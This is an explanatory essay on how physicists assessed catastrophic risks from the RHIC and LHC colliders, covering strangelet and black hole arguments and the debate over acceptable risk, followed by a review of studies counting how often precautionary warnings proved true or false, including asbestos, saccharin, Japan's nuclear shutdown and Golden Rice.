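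The same reasoning applies to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva to collide protons. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official safety report, estimated that 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions over its lifetime. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

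This argument has a gap, because a collider might leave dangerous objects in the Earth that cosmic rays never have. In a collider, the momentum of one beam cancels that of the other, so anything new may be left almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products keep the ray's momentum and continue at close to the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up in the first nucleus it hit, while one moving at less than about a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of surviving. A fast, electrically neutral black hole could pass right through the Earth.

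### The safety case for RHIC

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the fears. They finished by the end of September 1999 and saw no reason for delay, according to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Dar, De Rújula and Heinz worked separately at CERN and found a way around the problem of speed:

1. Cosmic rays sometimes collide with each other in space. When two of nearly equal energy meet almost head-on, the products are slow, as they are in a collider.
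2. Slow strangelets would stay in the surrounding gas, which later collapses to form stars.
3. A negative strangelet would convert its star into strange matter, releasing energy like a supernova.
4. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers can explain most of them in other ways.

From this they calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, RHIC's annual risk was below two in a billion. If stars took about a trillion years to convert, the upper limit on the risk would be a hundred times higher.

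Dar and colleagues' method was much less reassuring about the LHC, which would also collide heavy nuclei for part of each year. Cosmic rays energetic enough to match those collisions are so rare that the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 50,000. Applying that factor to the RHIC figure gives an upper limit on the annual risk of about one in 10,000. They acknowledged that showing the LHC was safe would require better arguments.

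The Brookhaven panel relied mainly on theory. A disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the collisions could make such a lump, and its most stable form were negatively charged. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason why either of the last two might hold. They added that the Moon had survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei.

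They also admitted that the evidence from nature would fail under special assumptions. If only gold nuclei made strangelets, only at RHIC's energies and only at rest, the Moon's survival would not be evidence of safety. If strangelets decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second, they would vanish before reaching a star but might still do damage in a laboratory. Adrian Kent examined such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* but accepted that they did not affect the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a loophole in the evidence for safety does not make a dangerous strangelet more likely to exist.

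### How small is small enough?

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, objected more strongly to how the two groups had described their limits. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel said that some of its weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that one of these limits allowed a chance of about one in 10,000 that RHIC would destroy the Earth within ten years. After he complained, the panel removed the remark, tightened the limit to one in 100,000 and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiment partly because of the first version, which was still on Brookhaven's website in April 2003.

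Dar and colleagues had made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their upper limit on the risk was two in a billion a year, which allows an average of one catastrophe in that time.

Kent then multiplied the limits by the world's population. Dar and colleagues' limit on the chance of disaster over ten years was 2 × 10⁻⁸, which for six billion people is an average of 120 deaths. The panel's weakest revised limit gave 60,000. Alvaro De Rújula called this multiplication "absurd". Kent replied that no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same average loss was at least as bad. British rules for nuclear waste capped the chance of killing about five people at one in a million a year. The equivalent cap on the chance of killing everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, two million times stricter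 than Dar and colleagues' limit.

These figures were upper limits, not estimates, and Kent said that the real risk might be zero. How low such a limit can go depends on how many suitable collisions have occurred in nature. The figure of 120 deaths therefore shows that the cosmic ray evidence was too weak to justify the experiment by itself, not that RHIC was dangerous. Most of the reassurance had to come from the theoretical arguments, and Kent deliberately left open whether they provided it.

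### Survivors always observe survival

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different flaw in the evidence from nature. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however often other planets are destroyed, so the Earth's long survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes this survivor effect using the probability P that a catastrophe occurs and the probability Q that observers survive it. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, then out of 100 similar planets, 50 escape the catastrophe and observers survive on five of the other 50. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets then have a catastrophe in their past, so the inhabitants of all 55 would put the chance at 9% when it was really 50%. If Q is zero, no observer ever finds a catastrophe in the record, whatever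 the value of P.

The effect weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. People could have seen the Moon or a distant star turn into strange matter and lived to report it, so the survival of those bodies still counts as evidence. Vacuum decay would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it reached them. Any observer could therefore have only a record of harmless collisions, like the 10⁴⁷ that Hut and Rees counted, which removes most of the support for the figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

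Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a replacement based on when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the decay reached them. The Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. Because colliders cause far fewer high-energy collisions than nature does, they put the added risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

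Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that this was a basic error for most catastrophes. If something destroys planets at a constant rate, but only after they form, then early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough to produce observers, and the Earth's age is no evidence about the rate. His objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the places where planets had yet to form. But he also showed that extending the estimate from natural disasters to colliders relied on a ratio of 1,000 that could be as low as 10 under the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions, so the figure of 10⁻¹² is not secure.

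### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. Two years later, two groups of theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions too small to notice. Gravity would spread into these dimensions and become much stronger at very short distances, so two colliding protons could form a black hole. By one prediction, the LHC would make up to one black hole a second. Theorists looked forward to this because they expected each one to evaporate at once in a distinctive burst of particles.

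CERN's first safety report on the LHC, in 2003, relied on that evaporation, known as Hawking radiation. In 2004 a prominent theorist questioned whether it happens, and CERN commissioned more work, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017). In June 2008, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) presented a three-part argument, with each part meant to hold if the one before it failed.

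The first safety argument was that the black holes should evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has observed Hawking radiation, but several independent calculations predict it. More generally, if quarks can combine to make a black hole, quantum theory allows the black hole to decay back into similar particles, and nothing is known that would slow this down.

The second layer of the argument covered black holes that did not evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge, because quarks are charged, and matter slows charged objects in a well-understood way. The Earth would have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays if their mass was below about 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts, the unit physicists also use for collision energy), and the Sun would have stopped much heavier ones, yet both the Earth and the Sun still exist. A black hole might conceivably lose its charge, but the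 process that would remove it is so closely related to Hawking radiation that it would probably fail too if evaporation failed.

The third layer dealt with black holes that were somehow both stable and neutral. Any that cosmic rays produced would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, but white dwarfs and neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of dead stars, would stop them. A black hole's growth depends on the distance at which extra dimensions begin to strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would still be tiny when the Sun died. If it is greater, the black hole could destroy the Earth much sooner, perhaps within thousands of years. But in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, Peskin (2008) explains that a black hole would then consume a white dwarf about ten thousand times faster than it would the Earth,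 and astronomers know of many white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano found that these old stars rule out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, which includes all the dangerous ones.

Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star, and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and colleagues relied on this study and wrote of "no conceivable danger". Johnson notes that CERN's scientific policy committee then described the Ellis report as "proof". The wording became stronger at each step, although the evidence stayed the same.

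### Plaga's objection

In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga described a kind of black hole that the three layers did not cover, in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga 2008). Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never evaporate. Plaga used a published model in which evaporation is very weak at first and strengthens as the black hole grows. In his example, the black hole grows to about a kilogram and then radiates energy as fast as it takes in matter. It would emit 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb every second. That would devastate the Earth but would be too faint to notice inside a white dwarf, so the survival of white dwarfs could not rule it out.

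Within weeks, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* that Plaga had used a formula for the wrong number of dimensions. They argued that the correct output was about a tenth of a millionth of a watt, 10²³ times less than Plaga had calculated. Plaga replied that they had applied the standard theory to his black hole, although his scenario was meant to replace that theory. The physicists who had developed the model he used then argued that it did not lead to catastrophic growth, but he objected that they had considered only some of the possible values of one unknown quantity.

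Plaga's scenario required an unconfirmed extra dimension, a minority theory of evaporation and a favourable value for that quantity, so there was good reason to think it very improbable. But he had found a case that the official review had not examined. He also proposed inexpensive precautions. CERN could raise the collision energy by no more than about a factor of two at a time, check the results for danger before going further, and design the detectors to recognise a long-lived black hole immediately.

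### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Someone who reads a report giving a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe might take that as the chance of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it is only the chance if the report is right. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is not, so

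P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X given A), which here is 10⁻⁹. Suppose that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that even with a flawed argument the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. Then

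P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, the risk would still be one in a million. Compton's three-in-a-million figure for the first atomic bomb does not include the possibility of such an error.

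One in 1,000 is a plausible error rate for a scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were examined as closely as the leading ones. They count about 30 steps in the supernova argument for RHIC, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. They also cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test, where capable physicists had left out an important reaction. At CERN in 2007, a magnet unit failed violently in a test because its designers and four engineering reviews had overlooked a simple balance of forces.

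Allowing for error can lower an estimate as well as raise it. But when the initial estimate is one in a billion, almost any realistic value of P(X given not A) is higher, so allowing for error raises the total.

A more serious objection is that the formula seems to rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, and the loss would be just as large. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do so, and that the world seems equally likely to end because someone did *not* drop it, so the two tiny risks cancel. Some physicists made a similar joke about the LHC, saying that quantum theory gave it a minuscule chance of producing dragons. Johnson calls this a straw man, because critics had described a specific mechanism that particular theories made possible.

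The reply about the pencil works, but it also shows the importance of P(X given not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people. If one safety argument in 10,000 was flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw had to be below about 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument. Part of such an argument already existed. Even if Giddings and Mangano had made a mistake about white dwarfs, there would be danger only if extra dimensions existed at the right scale and the LHC could make black holes that lost their charge but did not evaporate. Ord and colleagues praised the study because a flaw in one part of its argument would not invalidate the others. Nobody had put numbers on these conditions, though, so it was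 impossible to say how far below 0.15% the figure lay.

### Lawsuits and the start-up

In March 2008 Wagner and another plaintiff asked a federal court in Hawaii to postpone the LHC's start by at least four months for a new safety assessment. The judge dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court agreed in August 2010. German courts rejected two challenges from one woman, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting Doomsday at the LHC*, a 2012 blog post that treats the fears as nonsense.

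The first protons circulated on 10 September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units and released six tons of helium into the tunnel. Repairs delayed the first collisions until November 2009, far longer than the plaintiffs had requested. CERN then raised the energy in stages, much as Plaga had recommended, but for technical reasons. It began its main research programme in March 2010 at 7 TeV, half the planned energy, and reached 8 TeV in 2012 and 13 TeV in 2015.

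RHIC had started in 2000, and neither machine has harmed the Earth, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. Fifteen years without a disaster are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with an annual risk as high as 18%. The cosmic ray argument had already set a far lower limit on the risk than the machines' own record ever could. The survivor effect weakens that record further, since nobody would have survived a sudden catastrophe to report it. Some of the feared processes would also be slow. A stable black hole that needed thousands of years to consume the Earth would have consumed very little of it by now.

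The detector data are more informative. Black holes that evaporated would have been harmless and easy to notice. The LHC's detectors have found none, so the collider is less likely to be producing black holes of any kind. At RHIC, particles containing strange quarks appeared in the proportions that a simple model of a hot gas predicts, and the same model predicts that strangelets would be even rarer at the LHC. People could have seen different results and survived, so the survivor effect does not weaken this evidence.

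### Was it right to go ahead?

Starting the LHC was probably a sound decision. No established theory predicted danger, and a disaster would have required several separate conclusions of well-tested physics to be wrong at once. The astronomical evidence did not depend on the Earth's survival. The safety case for RHIC was weaker because it relied more on theory about a poorly understood form of matter. If a disaster required four independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a thousand, the risk would be one in a trillion, or less than a hundredth of a death on average. But the panel never estimated those chances or showed that the conditions were independent. Delaying RHIC by some months for a second review would have been a small loss compared with what was at stake, and the review could have corrected the errors that Kent found. One argument against delay was that it might have helped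 CERN, Brookhaven's rival, but that is a poor reason to accept a risk on behalf of the public.

The reviews came late. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that physicists could have asked about strangelets before earlier, lower-energy machines began colliding heavy nuclei, and they thought those machines were more likely than RHIC to make strangelets. Giddings and Mangano published their study less than three months before the LHC started. Tegmark and Bostrom identified the survivor effect in RHIC's safety case after the collider had run for five years.

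The reviewers were not independent either. Wilczek assessed a hazard that he had publicly called implausible, and Busza led one of the experiments at RHIC. Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked in CERN's theory division, including Mangano, whose own study was the group's main evidence on black holes. John Ellis, another member, said in 2010 that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion", though he accepted that the public was entitled to see the arguments. In 2007 CERN's chief scientist told *The New Yorker* that its staff were told to describe the probability of disaster as zero instead of very small. None of this makes their physics wrong, and detached experts were scarce because about half the world's particle physicists used CERN. But CERN could have paid a separate team to look for ways the collider might be dangerous, as Ord and colleagues recommended. Kent wanted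 governments to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculated the actual one, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

Physicists have started assessing the risks of the next collider earlier, before anyone has begun to build it. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the black hole analysis for a proposed 100 TeV machine. They ruled out stable charged black holes and examined new ways in which nature might produce neutral ones. Such work will be harder for each larger machine, because cosmic ray collisions above 100 TeV are rare and become rarer as the energy rises, so they provide less evidence.

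## How often warnings and precautions have proved mistaken

Leaded petrol, the ozone hole and the 1976 swine flu campaign became famous because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often warnings are right. The share of true warnings in such a collection depends on whether the collector looked for disasters that followed ignored warnings or scares that came to nothing. A fair count requires selecting warnings without regard to their outcome and then establishing how many were true. Few researchers have tried this, and most of the counting has been part of a political dispute over the precautionary principle.

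### Weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle

The principle took shape in Germany in the 1970s, when officials were trying to deal with dying forests before anyone had established the cause. The best-known version comes from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments agreed that if damage may be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. They did not specify when to act. In the rule for acting early, this version means that p can be well below 1, but the cost C still counts.

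Other versions of the precautionary principle are stricter. In 1990 the countries around the North Sea promised to act against persistent, toxic substances that build up in living things, "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". In 1998 a group of scientists and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, added that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Read literally, this rule could block almost anything, as a defender of leaded petrol had pointed out in 1975.

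Much of the disagreement over the precautionary principle is about which version people mean. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the weak form is compatible with a similarly weak rule in favour of innovation. *How the EU strangles innovation* blames the principle for severe damage to European farming and calls for abandoning it. Under the definition in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, officials should weigh the pros and cons of both action and inaction, which is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis under uncertainty.

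### Collections of missed warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 case histories, on subjects including overfishing, X-rays, asbestos and mad cow disease. A second volume in 2013 added 20 more. The editors asked each author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, and what losses resulted from their action or inaction.

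The authorities usually acted many years or decades late. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust injured workers and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. Britain decided in 1998 to ban white asbestos, the last type in use. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there, and researchers expected it to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

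Ignorance explains only part of the delay. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* concludes that in many cases adequate information existed long before regulators acted, but that it never reached them or they discounted it. Sometimes the evidence was missing because nobody had looked for it. British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986 and reassured the public that there was no evidence of certain dangers. They did not start testing whether cows passed the disease to their calves until 1989, and the tests eventually showed that they did.

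Authorities moved faster when the harm was rare and easy to recognise. For three chemicals, four to seven cases of an unusual cancer or of damaged sperm were enough to prompt regulation. The Agency judged that five of the 34 histories describe genuinely precautionary action, including France's 1984 ban on a toxic boat paint.

These collections are good evidence that people can be very slow to respond to a true warning. They cannot show what share of warnings are true, because the first volume's editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were already clear. The volume would look the same if its 14 warnings were the only ones ever raised, or if another 1,400 had come to nothing and only about 1% of all warnings had been right.

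The editors did look for false alarms. They asked industry representatives for examples, and some recommended a booklet describing about 25. According to the European Environment Agency, when the editors asked for the strongest half dozen, those representatives decided that the examples were not robust enough. Other candidates included the year 2000 computer bug and a ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea.

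The authors also had a stake in their subjects. Joe Farman, who had helped discover the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, and two other contributors worked for Greenpeace. Such people know the evidence well, but few would be quick to conclude that a warning was exaggerated. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the first volume, Maynard agreed that officials should clearly have heeded some warnings but found other cases "a little less clear".

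### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched for cases that critics had called false alarms, interviewed experts, and compiled a list of 88. Of these, 27 came at least partly from one booklet, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again in the 2013 volume.

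The study counted a case as a regulatory false alarm if a government had acted against a suspected risk, by a ban, a label or some other binding measure, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was not real. On the study's scale, which was borrowed from climate science, "high confidence" means a probability of at least 67%. The study looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for national ones, and used individual studies only when there were no reviews.

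| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks that critics had called false alarms included ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false alarms was not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future.

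The reviewers confirmed four of the 88 alleged false alarms, or 4.5%. This is not the share of all warnings that prove false, because the list left out warnings that everyone accepts as true and needless regulations that no critic had noticed. The figure measures how reliable the critics were, and even for that it is too low, because a third of the cases were unresolved. Of the 32 cases that the reviewers judged to be either real risks or false alarms, 12.5% were false alarms.

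### The four confirmed cases

Besides the swine flu campaign, the confirmed cases concerned a sweetener, a crop disease and a way of preserving food.

In 1977 a study found that saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats. American law prohibited food additives that caused cancer in animals, so the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban. After protests from dieters and diabetics, Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Researchers later concluded that saccharin caused the tumours through a process specific to rats, and the label requirement ended in 2000. The label was still a reasonable precaution, because nobody could have known this in 1977 and it did little harm, since people could go on using saccharin.

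Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected another bad year and had farmers plant more maize in 1971. The blight returned as predicted but did far less damage than the department had expected, probably because of the weather.

Food irradiation kills insects and bacteria with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. American regulators approved it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963. They withdrew permission for bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no further uses until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated at up to 10 kilograys was safe. The lost benefit is uncertain. By one official estimate, irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. But shoppers were reluctant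 to buy irradiated food even after regulators allowed it, and better hygiene could have prevented some of the same illness.

Critics of precaution mainly fear needless restriction of a technology. Only saccharin and irradiation are examples of this, because swine flu and corn blight were natural hazards. Hansen and Tickner add that false alarms can have benefits, such as new sweeteners and better monitoring of disease. Some of these benefits were real, but the same money and effort could have produced others elsewhere, so the benefits cannot simply be subtracted from the losses.

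### How the definition shaped the count

Clearing a suspected hazard usually takes longer than confirming one. A cluster of rare tumours can establish harm within a few years, while showing that a product does not cause cancer requires large studies over decades. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans when Hansen and Tickner wrote.

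This difference can badly distort a count. Suppose that half of 100 alarms are true, and that research confirms 80% of the true ones but clears only 20% of the false ones. A reviewer will find 40 real risks, ten false alarms and 50 unresolved cases. If the reviewer counts only the settled cases, a fifth of the alarms will appear to be false, when half of them are.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the reviewers had also set too low a standard for calling a risk real, in some cases relying on a statistical association that might not be causal or treating a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a fact. By such criteria, a risk that does not exist can count as real. The objection affects doubtful entries such as the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG), which the reviewers classed as a real risk, but it does not justify critics who dismissed global warming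 or ozone depletion.

Excluding alarms that led to no regulation suits a count of mistaken regulations better than an estimate of how often warnings are wrong. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no such link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the review does not count the case as a false alarm. But vaccination rates in Britain fell, which left more children exposed to measles. If all 11 alarms that led to no regulation were false, false alarms would make up 15 of 43 settled cases, or 35%. That is an upper limit, because one of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women.

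The reviewers were not neutral. Tickner had taken part in the Wingspread meeting and had reviewed the Agency's first collection before publication, and Krayer von Krauss had co-written one of its chapters. Most of the lists they checked came from writers with the opposite sympathies. The reviewers published their verdict on every case, so others can challenge their classifications, as Cox did.

The low historical rate of false alarms would no longer apply if regulators began acting on much weaker evidence. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms are rare partly because regulators already try hard to avoid them, and because courts and required cost-benefit studies make it difficult to act on weak evidence. If so, their rarity reflects a demanding standard of proof. Regulators who act only when a hazard is at least 80% likely should be wrong no more than a fifth of the time. If they began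 acting on hazards with a 10% chance of being real, most of the additional measures would prove needless, though each might still be a sound decision if enough harm was at stake.

### Warnings from 1948 to 1971

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, came closer to a fair count in a book published in 2004. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, describes his method. He started from a list that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had published in 1977, of technologies that had caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971. He took the 31 cases that involved warnings about health and used a further generation of research to decide which had been right. They included thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays, oral contraceptives and artificial sweeteners called cyclamates, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological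 Risks?*

Mazur judged 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) valid and 13 mistaken. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of warnings of this kind that are valid is wide, from about 40% to 75%.

The source of a warning in the press was the best guide to whether it was true. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true when the news was not already full of other health scares. Heavily publicised warnings were right about as often as others.

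These signs are useful but can mislead. Rachel Carson, whose 1962 book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, was a writer with some scientific training and did not work at a research institution. Her warning also came soon after other health scares. It should have looked doubtful by Mazur's criteria, but it was right at least about the harm to wildlife. The criteria work better for the first warning about CFCs, which came from two chemists reporting ordinary research, and for the failed swine flu forecast, which came from a government agency.

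Lawless drew up his list before most of the later evidence existed, so hindsight influenced it less than it did the Agency's collections. Selection still affected the list, because some cases, such as thalidomide, were already settled by 1977, and a warning had to cause a public controversy to be included. Mazur's rate is therefore little guide to warnings that nobody outside a laboratory noticed. The list also included no hazard that threatened to kill everyone who could have recorded the result.

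Two careful studies can also give very different error rates for some of the same events because they use different tests. Mazur judged whether the warning was right, while Hansen and Tickner judged whether a government imposed a measure that later proved baseless. Hansen and Tickner attribute seven of their 88 alleged false alarms to Mazur, including MSG, mercury in fish and the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries, but confirmed none of them as false alarms. They classed two as real risks and spread the rest over their other categories.

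More recent writers still argue from lists of examples. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a paper on whether AI will erode human knowledge, recalls that people feared writing, printing, the telephone and the internet for similar reasons. It concludes that "the base rate is informative", while accepting that AI may differ because it can replace reasoning itself. But a handful of remembered scares doesn't establish a base rate, because such a selection can make warnings seem mistaken more often than they are, just as a collection of disasters can make them seem right more often than they are.

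### The risks of precaution itself

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He held that nobody can know in advance which new things will prove harmful, and that societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. In his view, a rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error also blocks discoveries that would have made people safer. He added that wealth protects people against dangers of every kind, including unforeseen ones, so costly precautions can weaken a society's general defences. By one estimate (Lutter, Morrall and Viscusi 1999), every $15 million of regulatory cost leads to about one additional death by making people poorer. A rule costing $1.5 billion a year would then have to save more than 100 lives a year to reduce deaths overall.

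Such estimates are rough, because wealth and health affect each other and some regulatory spending becomes other people's income. Wildavsky's argument about trial and error is stronger, but it depends on errors being visible, limited and reversible. The trial of leaded petrol lasted half a century, and almost nobody checked the results. Wildavsky accepted that prevention made sense for well-understood dangers, but his judgement of particular dangers was uneven. Hansen and Tickner list seven risks that they say he called false alarms, and they class five of them as real, including acid rain and global warming.

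In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle, as a rule against taking risks, forbids every option, because regulation, inaction and everything between them carry some risk. He argued that people find the principle useful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, they may see the danger of a new drug and miss the illness it would have cured. A National Academies discussion of cancer regulation makes a related point, that a cautious approach to suspected hazards protects people only if removing the hazards creates no significant new risks.

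In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which are used to cure meat, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, and no single substitute had all their useful properties. American officials decided against a ban, and in 1978 they required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical to hinder the harmful reaction. Nitrite residues in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of their earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

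Sunstein's argument refutes the strong principle but hardly weakens the Rio version, which asks for cost-effective measures. Under that version, governments still have to estimate the harm a precaution would cause, and critics cite two cases in which they think that harm was very large.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's other nuclear reactors closed one by one for inspection, and most stayed shut for years. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions. In a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. They found that higher prices led households to use less electricity, which increased deaths in very cold weather.

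One study estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the effect was similar elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600. For the Fukushima accident itself, the study cited 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation and a projection of about 130 from radiation.

The comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the shutdown could not undo the deaths from the accident and could save lives only by preventing another one. On these figures, it would have had to prevent more than three accidents like Fukushima in four years to save as many lives as were lost because of it.

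That was very unlikely. Hansen and Tickner cite a 1975 American study that put the chance of an accident like the one at Three Mile Island, which was much less serious, at between one in 25,000 and one in 250 for each year a reactor runs. At those rates, fifty reactors running for four years would have had between 0.008 and 0.8 such accidents on average. The study left out human error, but including it would probably not have made a much more serious accident likely.

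The shutdown has better defences. A worse accident could have forced the evacuation of Tokyo, and the actual one drove well over 100,000 people from their homes, a loss not included in a count of deaths. The government could also have made the precaution less deadly by subsidising winter heating while the reactors were closed. However, the estimate leaves out deaths from the additional air pollution, which count against the shutdown. A pause for inspection straight after a meltdown was easy to justify on safety grounds, but keeping most reactors closed for years was much harder.

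Hansen and Tickner dispute critics' claim that precaution halted the building of nuclear plants in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They point out that orders had already collapsed because of high borrowing costs and slow growth in demand. By late 1975, power companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. The OECD argues that restricting technologies that could limit climate change also has dangers, so officials should first ask which choice is actually precautionary.

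### The delay of Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version of the rice in 2000, but environmental groups opposed it. For two decades, no country allowed farmers to grow it commercially.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, used the theory of option value to calculate how large the feared costs of Golden Rice would have to be to justify delaying it in India. They found that the government must have acted as if those costs were at least $199 million a year. They estimated that a decade of delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone.

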